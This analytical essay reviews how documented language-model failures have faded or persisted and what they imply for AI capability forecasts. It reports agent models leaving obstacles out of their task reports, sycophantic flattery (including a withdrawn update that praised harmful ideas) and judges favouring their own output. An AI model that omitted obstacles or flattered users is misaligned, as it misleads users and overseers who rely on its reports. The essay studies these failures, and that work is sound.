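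Some findings stopped being true much sooner than others. Gubailovsky reports that models stopped reasoning at excessive length about simple arithmetic within about six weeks of the paper that described the problem. A tendency to describe Black women stereotypically as "resilient" lasted more than three years. The average was about 16 months, but it would be a poor estimate of how long a new finding will last because it leaves out findings that are still true. A chart in the same article shows that about 60% of the reported flaws were still noticeable two years after publication.

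### How far to trust the verdicts

Famous failures may fade faster than obscure ones. A striking failure attracts citations, but also the attention of developers, who can fix it. In Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* (2026), the computer scientist Mark Finlayson describes AI companies as busy "producing models that respond to observed problems." Little-known findings might therefore hold up more often than famous ones when retested.

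Fifty findings are also a small sample. Even if Queen and Zou had picked them at random from all published failures, 22 out of 50 would be compatible with a true share anywhere from 31% to 58%. Comparisons between topics are even weaker. Three of the ten findings about models as judges, reviewers and raters persisted or strengthened, compared with eight of the other 40. If one of those three had faded, both shares would have been 20%.

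A trend line can hide models that still fail. Suppose eight of ten recent models show 5% of the original effect and the other two show 75%. The average is 19%, so the finding would count as expired if the trend line passed through that point, even though users of the other two models would see little improvement. Queen and Zou acknowledge this problem. Fabricated citations are a real example, since some recent models still produce them. The trend also depends on which models came out when. In the One-Word Census, an apparent drift towards conventional answers shrank by more than half when Parikh compared models of similar size.

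An expired finding does not always mean that a bias has gone. One of the 22 was that models prefer abstracts written by AI to those written by people, but the fitted trend for this effect fell below zero. Any value below a fifth counts as expired, including a negative one, so the category can include biases that have reversed.

Newer models may also have seen the old prompts in training, so a model could pass a published test and still have the underlying weakness. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) gives an idea of how much models remember about research papers. It showed models the titles of 60 papers on which ICLR, a machine-learning conference, had already made its 2026 decisions. Claude Opus 5.5 recognised 28 of them, and it named a first author 27 times, always correctly. It recognised ten of the 15 papers chosen for talks and none of 20 invented titles. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6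 Astra recognised none of the 60.

A model can recognise a paper's title without having memorised its prompts, so this is only indirect evidence. But the higher figure for the papers chosen for talks suggests that models are more likely to memorise prominent work, and Queen and Zou deliberately chose prominent work. One way to check would be to see whether the effects faded more in models that recognise the original papers than in models that don't. Memorisation would help little with some findings. For example, a model that had memorised a request for a literature review would still need to supply real references.

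Asking a model whether it knows a paper is not a reliable check on its own. While reviewing 284 submissions to the next ICLR conference, Claude Opus 4.6 said 19 times that it recognised the paper. All 19 papers first appeared online three to nine months after the model's release.

The retest also can't detect failures that nobody had documented. Models now almost always count the Rs in "strawberry" correctly, yet in early 2026 many recommended walking to a car wash to get a car washed. If developers fix each famous example but not the general weakness, old findings will stop replicating while new failures of the same kind appear. Detecting this requires a test with new questions.

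### Sycophancy

Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy. Six of the 11 findings about sycophancy and deception no longer hold, including the finding that models abandon a correct answer when a user objects. But models' tendency to match their praise to the user's preference has grown stronger.

Training may explain the split. Developers can reward a model for keeping a correct factual answer, but they have no such standard for judging its praise of a poem. If people prefer responses that share their enthusiasm, preference training will reward enthusiasm. In an extreme case in April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the chatbot praised almost any idea, including harmful ones. Gubailovsky recounts that the company admitted relying too heavily on users' immediate likes and dislikes. Withdrawing the update removed the worst behaviour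 but didn't change the incentive to share users' enthusiasm.

Like homogenisation, flattery of this kind is hard to notice in a single conversation, because each response may seem reasonable on its own. A tester can reveal it by showing a model the same poem twice, once as a user who says they love it and once as a user who says they dislike it, and comparing the reviews.

Researchers often measure the other form of sycophancy by the flip rate, the share of answers a model changes after a challenge. The flip rate can be misleading on its own. In the table, three imaginary models each answer 100 questions and get 70 right. The user then objects to every answer.

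| | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Flip rate | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20 | 0 | 20% | 50 |
| Model B | 0 | 20 | 20% | 90 |
| Model C | 0 | 0 | 0% | 70 |

Models A and B have the same flip rate, but the challenge helps one and harms the other. Model C looks the most resistant to pressure, yet it is less useful than model B because it never reconsiders. A test should therefore report changes from wrong to right separately from changes from right to wrong. It should also distinguish a bare "I think you're wrong" from an objection that contains evidence, since a good model ought to respond to evidence. The finding that no longer held in the retest concerned only correct answers, so it does not mix the two kinds of change.

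The flip rate after one objection can also understate how often a model gives way when a user persists. If a model had an independent 3% chance of giving way to each objection, it would give way at least once in a series of ten about 26% of the time. Real objections are not independent, and a user who adds new arguments may be more persuasive than one who repeats the same complaint. According to *Study*, a University of Arizona news release about research on seven models, models gave in to misinformed pressure and argument in conversation, and one-off interactions may not reveal this weakness. That result is compatible with the expired finding if the newer models resist a single challenge but not a sustained one.

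### Judges that favour their own output

Queen and Zou found that models acting as judges now favour their own output more strongly than the original paper reported. Jinming Yang and colleagues tested 20 models and found that greater capability did not reduce this self-preference and could make it worse, according to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026).

Self-preference is difficult to measure because the model doing the judging may have given the better answer. Suppose a model picks its own answers over a rival's 70% of the time. If independent human raters pick that model's answers 60% of the time, only the remaining ten points suggest bias. As models improve, the 70% could rise because the answers are getting better, so a good test needs a standard that doesn't come from the judge.

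The size of the bias also seems to depend on the task. In *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (Garg, 2026), models with different trained characters scored the same stories. A judge's character changed its scores, but judges only slightly favoured stories from their own character or model family. The bias is narrower than a general preference for machine-written text, since models no longer prefer AI-written abstracts and their preference for longer answers has weakened.

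Self-preference matters for many measurements of hallucination and homogenisation, because researchers now use models to grade the outputs. The risk is smaller in studies where the judge compares an answer with a source than in those where it rates the quality of fiction. In HalluHard, for example, the judge was an OpenAI model, but it found fewer hallucinations in the answers of Claude Opus 4.5 with search than in those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with search, so self-preference can't have produced that ranking.

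### Uneven random numbers

The third finding that has strengthened is that models choose random numbers unevenly. If someone asks for a number from 1 to 100, a fair choice gives each number a probability of 1%, and two answers match 1% of the time. If a model gives one number 40% of the time, two answers match at least 16% of the time. A user who sees only one answer can't notice this, because any single number looks random.

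Of the three strengthened findings, the preference for one number over the others is the closest to homogenisation. It is like a preference for oak among trees, and post-training can strengthen both. It is also one of the easiest failures to avoid, because a model that can run code can call a random-number generator. The danger is in tasks where nobody thinks to use one, such as when someone asks a chatbot to assign people to groups or pick which records to inspect.

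### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) present a Google DeepMind test for the kind of elementary error that people post on social media. They sorted posted examples by the skill involved and wrote new questions for each skill. One question shows a photograph and asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

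The exam has 544 questions in 136 families, each with an original question and three variations that change details such as the wording, objects or layout. Models attempt the questions repeatedly, so the results show both whether a model can solve a problem at all and whether it does so every time. An ordinary score combines the two.

If a model has a probability $p$ of answering a question correctly on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then over four attempts

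$$P(\text{right at least once}) = 1-(1-p)^4 \qquad P(\text{right every time}) = p^4$$

If a model has a 90% chance of getting a task right on each independent attempt, it will succeed at least once in four attempts 99.99% of the time, but it will succeed on all four only 66% of the time. Benchmarks that give credit for one success in several attempts can therefore make an unreliable model look nearly perfect.

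| | Top five models |
|---|---|
| Right on a single attempt | 96% to 98% |
| Families solved at least once | 100% |
| Families solved consistently | 80.5% to 92.4% (average 85.8%) |

The last row requires a model to succeed across both repeated attempts and the variations in a family. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra led with 92.4%, according to Faisal (2026) in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. Across all 18 models, the share of families solved at least once exceeded the share solved consistently by 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. One model solved almost every family at least once but only 18.6% of them consistently.

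These errors are spread unevenly. A model with an independent 97% chance of success on each attempt would answer four questions four times each without a mistake only 61% of the time. The top five models did much better, which suggests that their mistakes cluster in particular families. Visual perception accounts for 73% of the wrong answers. More reasoning time helped much less with these questions than with text and symbols, presumably because reasoning can't recover a detail the model misread in the picture.

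The exam does not measure how often models fail ordinary easy questions. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, got it wrong at least once in four attempts. With 20 attempts across the models, a question that each model got wrong only 2% of the time would have a one-in-three chance of qualifying. The researchers also required each failure to be simple to explain, relatable and shocking, so the questions are skewed towards mistakes that look absurd.

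This selection took place in May and June 2026, before the strongest models in the final results existed. The questions were therefore not chosen for those models' mistakes, which makes their remaining errors more informative. The comparison with people is less exact, because most people can answer the questions, but one person might not get every version right on every attempt. For example, someone counting mugs in 16 similar pictures might make a mistake.

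The results fit the retest better than they first appear to. Queen and Zou measured how much of a known effect remains, and by that standard a failure that has dropped from 50% of the time in older models to 3% in a current one is nearly gone. Humanity's First Exam tests whether the failure ever happens. Even a rare failure can be a nuisance, especially in automated work where a model repeats the same step thousands of times. At a 3% error rate, 1,000 steps would produce about 30 errors.

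### Long conversations

The tendency of models to lose track of instructions over several turns is one of the findings that have weakened but still hold. Some errors would accumulate even if a model never got worse as a conversation went on. A model that handles each turn correctly 98% of the time, independently, gets through ten turns without an error only 82% of the time. Showing that length itself does harm therefore requires evidence that the error rate per turn rises.

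HalluHard found such a rise in every subject except programming, where later requests tended to be narrower. The effect of length therefore depends on the requests in later turns.

A model rereads the whole conversation before each reply, so an early mistake becomes part of what it works from. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that assistants have extra confidence in their own answers, so the model may not catch the mistake. A user who suspects that an early error is distorting later answers can start a new conversation and supply only facts they have checked.

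### Reports that leave out obstacles

When a model works as an agent, using software tools to carry out a task, the user often sees only its final report. In November 2026, OpenAI described a failure in such reports in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The two new models behaved about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of the company's alignment tests, and better in simulated office work. But in two tests they were more likely to leave out an obstacle that had kept them from finishing part of the task, such as a missing file.

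This kind of omission can mislead readers without any false statement. Suppose an agent has to combine sales figures from 12 regional files, finds only 11, and reports a total without mentioning the missing file. A test that checks claims one by one might find no hallucination, but a reader would assume the total covers all 12 regions. To detect the omission, a tester needs either a record of what the agent did or a task with a planted obstacle that the report should mention.

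OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, made the omissions much less common. This suggests that the models can report obstacles but often don't unless instructed to. The rate will therefore differ between products that run the same model, as it did with the car-wash question. OpenAI compared only a few of its own models, so the result doesn't show whether agents in general are becoming less candid. GPT-6.2 Astra also leads on Humanity's First Exam, so one kind of reliability improved in the same release in which another got worse.

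### How old a finding is when it appears

Readers who want to know which failures still exist also have to allow for the time that research takes. Gabashvili (2026), in *When Technology Outruns Science*, analysed 1,845 papers and preprints from 2023 to 2026 that compared language models with one another or with a standard such as human performance. For each study, she counted the days from the release of the newest model tested to the study's publication. The median was 474 days, or 15.6 months, and the other models tested were generally older still.

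The median age of the models being tested more than doubled between 2023 and 2025, then fell slightly in 2026. Some of the early increase was unavoidable, because in 2023 there were few older chatbots to test. By 2026, among studies of models with an identifiable successor, 97% came out after the successor did.

Peer review is responsible for less of the delay than one might expect. Gabashvili split the age of the model into two parts:

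$$\text{age at publication} = \text{age at submission} + \text{time from submission to publication}$$

Among journal articles with usable dates that came out after the model they tested had a successor, 80.6% reached the journal when the successor was already out. Even compared with journal submissions instead of published articles, preprints tested models that were an average of 109 days newer, after adjustment. Faster reviewing would therefore solve only part of the problem, because time also goes on choosing a model, running the study, writing it up, and sometimes submitting it to other journals first.

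In a commentary on Queen and Zou, the blogger Stephen Turner gives a typical example. An article in *PLOS One* from April 2026 reports that doctoral students outperform generative AI on fill-in-the-blank and long-answer questions. The only AI in the study was GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024 and which was already 19 months old when the journal received the article in December 2025. The article acknowledges this limitation. Its result may be sound for GPT-4o, but it is weak evidence of how students would compare with the models available in 2026.

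Gabashvili's collection contains many health studies, so the median may not hold for every field. She cites a separate analysis of 5,343 medical papers that found a similar figure, 14.2 months. She also cautions that a newer model isn't necessarily better at the task studied, and that its release doesn't make an earlier finding false. A two-year-old study may still be a good guide to the kinds of failure that persist or strengthen. For failures that fade, the model's age at publication adds to the finding's lifetime, which Queen and Zou count from publication. If a paper's model was already 15.6 months old and the effect fades after 16 months, the model is more than two and a half years old by then.

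Findings also become harder to check as models age. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (2026) examined 20,575 papers that used closed models from major companies. By June 2026, 71.6% of them relied on at least one model that its developer had deprecated, meaning marked for retirement, and 34.3% included at least one that the developer had already shut down. Nobody outside the company can rerun an experiment on a model that has been shut down. Even when a model is still running, other researchers may not know which version to use, because only 14% of mentions of closed models gave the exact version.

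## What do these failures imply for forecasts of near-term capability?

Hallucination and sameness are weak evidence against forecasts of rapid progress in mathematics and programming, because software or a careful reader can reject most wrong answers. They are stronger evidence against forecasts that AI will soon choose research projects or take over whole occupations, because much of that work is hard to check. The most prominent forecasts of 2026 are of the second kind.

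### Two forecasts, twenty years apart

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, expects those milestones very soon. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines a superhuman AI researcher as one good enough that an AI company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the world's best human researchers without AI.

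The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates for a different milestone. AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) estimated when AI would outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The AI must do so on at least 90% of the job's non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

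| Forecasters | Milestone | Condition | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | No substantial deliberate slowdown | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Experts, April–May 2026 | AI better than 90th-percentile professionals | Most of the panel agrees before 2100 that it exists | Median 2050 |
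| Superforecasters, April–May 2026 | The same | The same | Median 2047 |

The median expert gives an 80% chance that the condition in the third row will hold. Without that condition, the same expert gives only about a 40% chance of reaching the milestone by 2050. The definitions can't explain the gap between the two groups, because beating top experts is harder than beating 90th-percentile professionals.

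Timing may explain some of it, because the biggest influence on the November forecast was a report published after the survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused roughly 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a speed-up of 1.7 times from AI alone. Even under their most aggressive earlier model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 was less than 4%. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore can't check METR's estimate.

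### Where reliability enters the forecasts

None of these milestones requires AI to stop making mistakes. A company could prefer a team of AI researchers to a human team even if the AI team invented a reference every day, as long as it found most of its errors and still did better research.

Forecasters account for reliability mainly through the measurements they extrapolate. One such measurement is the length of software tasks, in human working time, that AI can complete with 80% success. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the task length an automated coder would need to reach from three years to one. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panels when AI would complete eight-hour tasks at that success rate. The median expert said 2030 and the median superforecaster said 2028.

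By August the AI Futures Project preferred to measure how much AI speeds up software engineers. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes a simple model in which the speed-up minus one doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo estimated that the current speed-up was 2 times, that the doubling time was five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a speed-up of 20 times. The speed-up minus one would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

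Forecasts start from an uncertain estimate of how much AI already speeds up work. A METR study found speed-ups of 1.04 to 1.2 times. METR thought these figures were too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees reported an average speed-up of 4 times.

Measurements of how much models speed up engineers already reflect part of the time lost to hallucination, because engineers work more slowly when they have to find and correct a model's mistakes. Task-length measurements reflect hallucination too, since a model that fails a task by inventing a function is scored as failing it. Anyone who lowers a forecast based on these measurements because models hallucinate may therefore count the same errors twice. To avoid that, a sceptic has to argue that error rates will stop falling, or that the errors matter more in real work than in the measurements.

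### The case for slower expectations

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus makes the first argument. He has long held that hallucinations and reasoning failures follow from the way language models work, so more data and computing power will not remove them. He favours systems that combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. Many famous failures have faded since he began making this case, which counts against it. But agents that run code or use proof-checking software already resemble the combination he recommends, so their success doesn't show that a neural network alone would have been enough.

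Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, are more concerned with the gap between what an agent can do and what it does every time. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), written with several colleagues, divides reliability into consistency between runs, robustness to small changes, predictable failure and limits on the harm an error can do. Across 14 models, recent gains in capability brought only small improvements in reliability. Humanity's First Exam later showed the same kind of gap in stronger models.

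This kind of unreliability appears to rule out long projects. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, the steps are independent, and any mistake ruins the result, its chance of completing a 100-step project is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%.

The usual reply is that agents can check their work. Let $\varepsilon$ be the chance of an error at each step, $c$ the share of errors that a check catches and repairs, and $n$ the number of steps. Then

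$$P(\text{success}) = \bigl(1-\varepsilon(1-c)\bigr)^n$$

A check that fixes nine errors in ten lowers the effective error rate from 1% to 0.1% and raises the chance of success over 100 steps to about 90%.

| Errors repaired | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.004% |
| Half | 61% | 0.7% |
| Nine in ten | 90% | 37% |
| 99 in 100 | 99% | 90% |

Each tenfold improvement in checking allows a project about ten times as long at the same success rate. The compounding argument therefore shows how good the checks must be for a project of a given length, rather than setting a fixed limit on what agents can do. But a model checking its own work may miss the errors it is most likely to make, which weakens this reply.

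### Task lengths at 50% and 80% success

METR's measurements roughly show how the argument works out in practice. For *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR times skilled people on software tasks and then has models attempt the same ones. A model's 50% time horizon is how long those people take on tasks that the model should complete in half of its attempts. The horizon measures task difficulty rather than the model's own working time, which is often several times shorter.

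If $t$ is the length of the task, $h$ the 50% horizon and $\beta$ the steepness with which success falls as tasks get longer, METR's curve is

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Setting the left side to 80% gives a horizon of $h\,(1/4)^{1/\beta}$. METR (2026), analysing its own assumptions, puts Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 12 hours, but the model's 80% horizon was only a little over one hour. By May 2026 the best 80% horizon, that of Claude Mythos Preview, had risen to three hours and six minutes, nearly what the Forecasting Research Institute's panels had expected for the end of the year. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, presumably at 50% success, and that this task length doubles every 3.6 months.

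Compounding explains only part of the gap between the two horizons. If Opus 4.6 made random, fatal slips at a constant rate, a 50% horizon of 12 hours would imply an 80% horizon of $12 \times \ln 0.8/\ln 0.5$, or nearly four hours, which is more than twice the measured figure. One reason is that tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty for a model. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. More careful checking would help with the mixed third, but the tasks it always failed may have required an ability it didn't have.

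Occasional failures on very easy tasks also distort the estimates. When METR replaced every Opus 4.6 failure on tasks under 15 minutes with a success, the 80% horizon nearly doubled. But the 50% horizon, which is the headline figure, fell from 12 hours to nine because the fitted curve became steeper. The same formula, extended to 99% success, would give Opus 4.6 a horizon of less than a minute. METR doesn't publish a 99% figure because measuring one would take many more short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could spoil the result.

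The trend in time horizons is more certain than any single estimate. Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

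Cotra's forecast shows the risk of expecting too little. In January 2026 she predicted a 50% horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, and by March she thought that was much too conservative. A horizon of one working week would be near the top of her original range, although METR has changed its tasks since then.

### From benchmark tasks to ordinary work

METR's original tasks were self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Most jobs involve other people, background knowledge and results that no program can score. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises the common reading of the graph as a sign that AI may soon replace many knowledge workers.

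Companies' internal data suggest that the difference is large. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based estimates of time horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The estimates were converted from a general capability score into METR horizons, which may account for some of the gap.

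A constant gap would only push back the forecast dates. With a doubling every 3.6 to 4 months, work that is 33 to 41 times harder would lag by about a year and a half to two years. More importantly, Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. If that continues, the delay will keep growing. This evidence covers only four months at one company, but it is more relevant to a forecast of automated research than any list of hallucinations.

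In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, even though two had the highest scores on Epoch's capabilities index.

### Why a false proof does little harm

An unreliable model can achieve a lot in mathematics when someone can recognise a correct answer. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026).

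By July, a counterexample found with Claude Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. The conjecture held that any polynomial map whose Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant has an inverse that is also a polynomial map. A mathematician can check a proposed counterexample by calculating the determinant and confirming that two different inputs give the same output, which makes an inverse impossible. Terence Tao notes in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that this one is extremely quick to verify and that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it.

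Suppose a model has a 5% chance of proving a theorem on each independent attempt. With a perfect check, 50 attempts give a 92% chance of at least one correct proof, and the false ones waste only computing time and effort. Without a check, the user has 50 confident proofs, of which two or three are probably right, and no way to tell which. The model hallucinates equally often in both cases. Because proofs can be checked, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra's overconfidence about open conjectures did not make its solutions to some of them less valuable.

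An imperfect check becomes less useful as correct answers get rarer. If one proposal in 1,000 is right and a reviewer wrongly approves 1% of the others, the reviewer will approve about ten bad proposals for every good one. Proof-checking software almost never approves a wrong answer, but a busy manager reading a plausible market analysis may do so often.

### Work that is hard to check

The ability to check results matters in training as well as in use. Reinforcement learning has brought large gains in programming and mathematics, where software can check the results. It is much harder to apply to choosing a research direction, because success may take years to confirm and people may disagree about it. Forecasts based on progress in checkable tasks may therefore overestimate progress elsewhere.

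METR tested this in November 2026 by adding longer and more open-ended tasks to its measurements. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes capabilities that matter for AI research as improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. In one task, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the results.

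Models are also getting better at designing tests. METR rated Opus 5.5 and other recent models "borderline above the bar" at this, compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. That seems to conflict with the finding that no design was useful, unless a design could meet the bar without being useful. Either way, the improvement in one year is a reason not to treat poor judgement as permanent.

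People can compensate for these failures by checking the AI's work, but that limits how much AI can speed up a project. Kokotajlo's threshold for an automated coder is a 20-fold speed-up. At that rate, people on a project that used to take 100 hours could spend no more than five hours on everything they still do, including reading and correcting the AI's work. Tests can make that possible for much software. A research plan may be quick to read, but finding out whether it was a good idea can take as long as doing the research.

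### Does sameness weaken large teams of agents?

Companies can run thousands of copies of a model, so some forecasts depend on what a large team of them could achieve. Adding agents helps most when they divide a project into separate pieces, as programmers do. If they vote on an answer or search for new ideas, the benefit depends on how much they differ from one another.

Suppose five models are each right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 94% of the time. But if 15% of the questions mislead all five models, and each model's other errors are independent, the vote is right only about 85% of the time. A thousand models misled by the same questions could do hardly any better.

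Different language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time. Errors were highly correlated even among accurate models from different companies. Those models are old, and a multiple-choice test offers few wrong answers, so 60% may exaggerate the overlap in open-ended work. The finding is still a reason to check a model's answers with tests or outside evidence instead of just asking a second model.

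Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined in *IdeaTaste* whether larger teams produce better research ideas. They gave agents the literature in four areas of AI up to the end of 2025 and had them write more than 90,000 proposals, which they compared with papers that human researchers published in 2026. A model judged whether each pair shared features such as a problem, motivation or approach, and rarer matches counted for more. The baseline was how well the human papers matched one another.

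The agents reached about 18% of the human level. Teams up to 17 times larger barely improved on this. The agents often chose the same problems as people but rarely the same concrete approaches.

A developer can make the ideas from a team of agents more varied without making them much more like the ideas that researchers pursue. In machine learning systems, one of the four areas, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored 17% for variety of ideas when its agents chose their own topics, compared with 85% for the human papers. Assigning topics and letting agents see earlier proposals raised its variety to 53%, but its score for matching human ideas rose only from 1.4% to 2.3%, well below the human level of 13.6%.

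To test whether proposals that nobody pursued in 2026 could still be excellent, experts reviewed proposals and papers without knowing which were which. They gave the lowest ratings to the proposals that matched no human paper, so these were mostly weaker ideas rather than missed opportunities. The main limitation is that at least four of the six models were small, fast or old, including Llama 4 Scout and Claude Haiku 4.5, so the results may not apply to the models that leading companies use for research.

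This matters for the AI Futures Project's forecast because one of its methods extrapolates "research taste", the ability to choose promising projects and experiments. In the median run of its main model that fits METR's estimate, AI has reached the taste of a typical researcher at an AI company by September 2026. IdeaTaste gives some reason to doubt that, although it doesn't test the same models or quite the same ability.

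### From a failure to a forecast

Before changing a forecast because of a documented failure, a reader can ask whether the failure persists, whether it affects the task being forecast, and whether people or software can work around it.

It can be hard to tell from an old study whether a failure will persist. Axios describes Oxford research in which AI often gave wrong health advice, mostly because of how people asked their questions. The study used GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, which newer models have surpassed. But users may still leave out important symptoms, so part of the problem could remain after the models improve.

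The table applies the test to a forecast of a superhuman AI researcher.

| Failure | Does it persist? | Does it affect AI research? | Is there a workaround? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscounting letters | Mostly gone | Hardly | Run a short program |
| Naming trees and fruits alike | Yes | Hardly | Ask for a list |
| Uneven random numbers | Yes, and stronger | Yes, when selecting samples | Use a random-number generator |
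| Inventing package names | Weaker, but not gone | Yes, when writing code | Check the registry |
| Leaving obstacles out of reports | Yes, in two recent models | Yes, people may trust a faulty result | Add instructions and read the activity log |
| Proposing weak research ideas | Yes, in the models tested | Yes, directly | Have people choose, which slows the work |

The failures in the first five rows are little reason to delay the forecast, because each is nearly gone, hardly matters for research or is easy to fix. The failure in the last row is a reason to delay it, because a company that still needs people to choose its projects has not automated its researchers. That weakness would matter much less for a forecast that AI will prove more theorems next year, because mathematicians can supply the problems and check the proofs.
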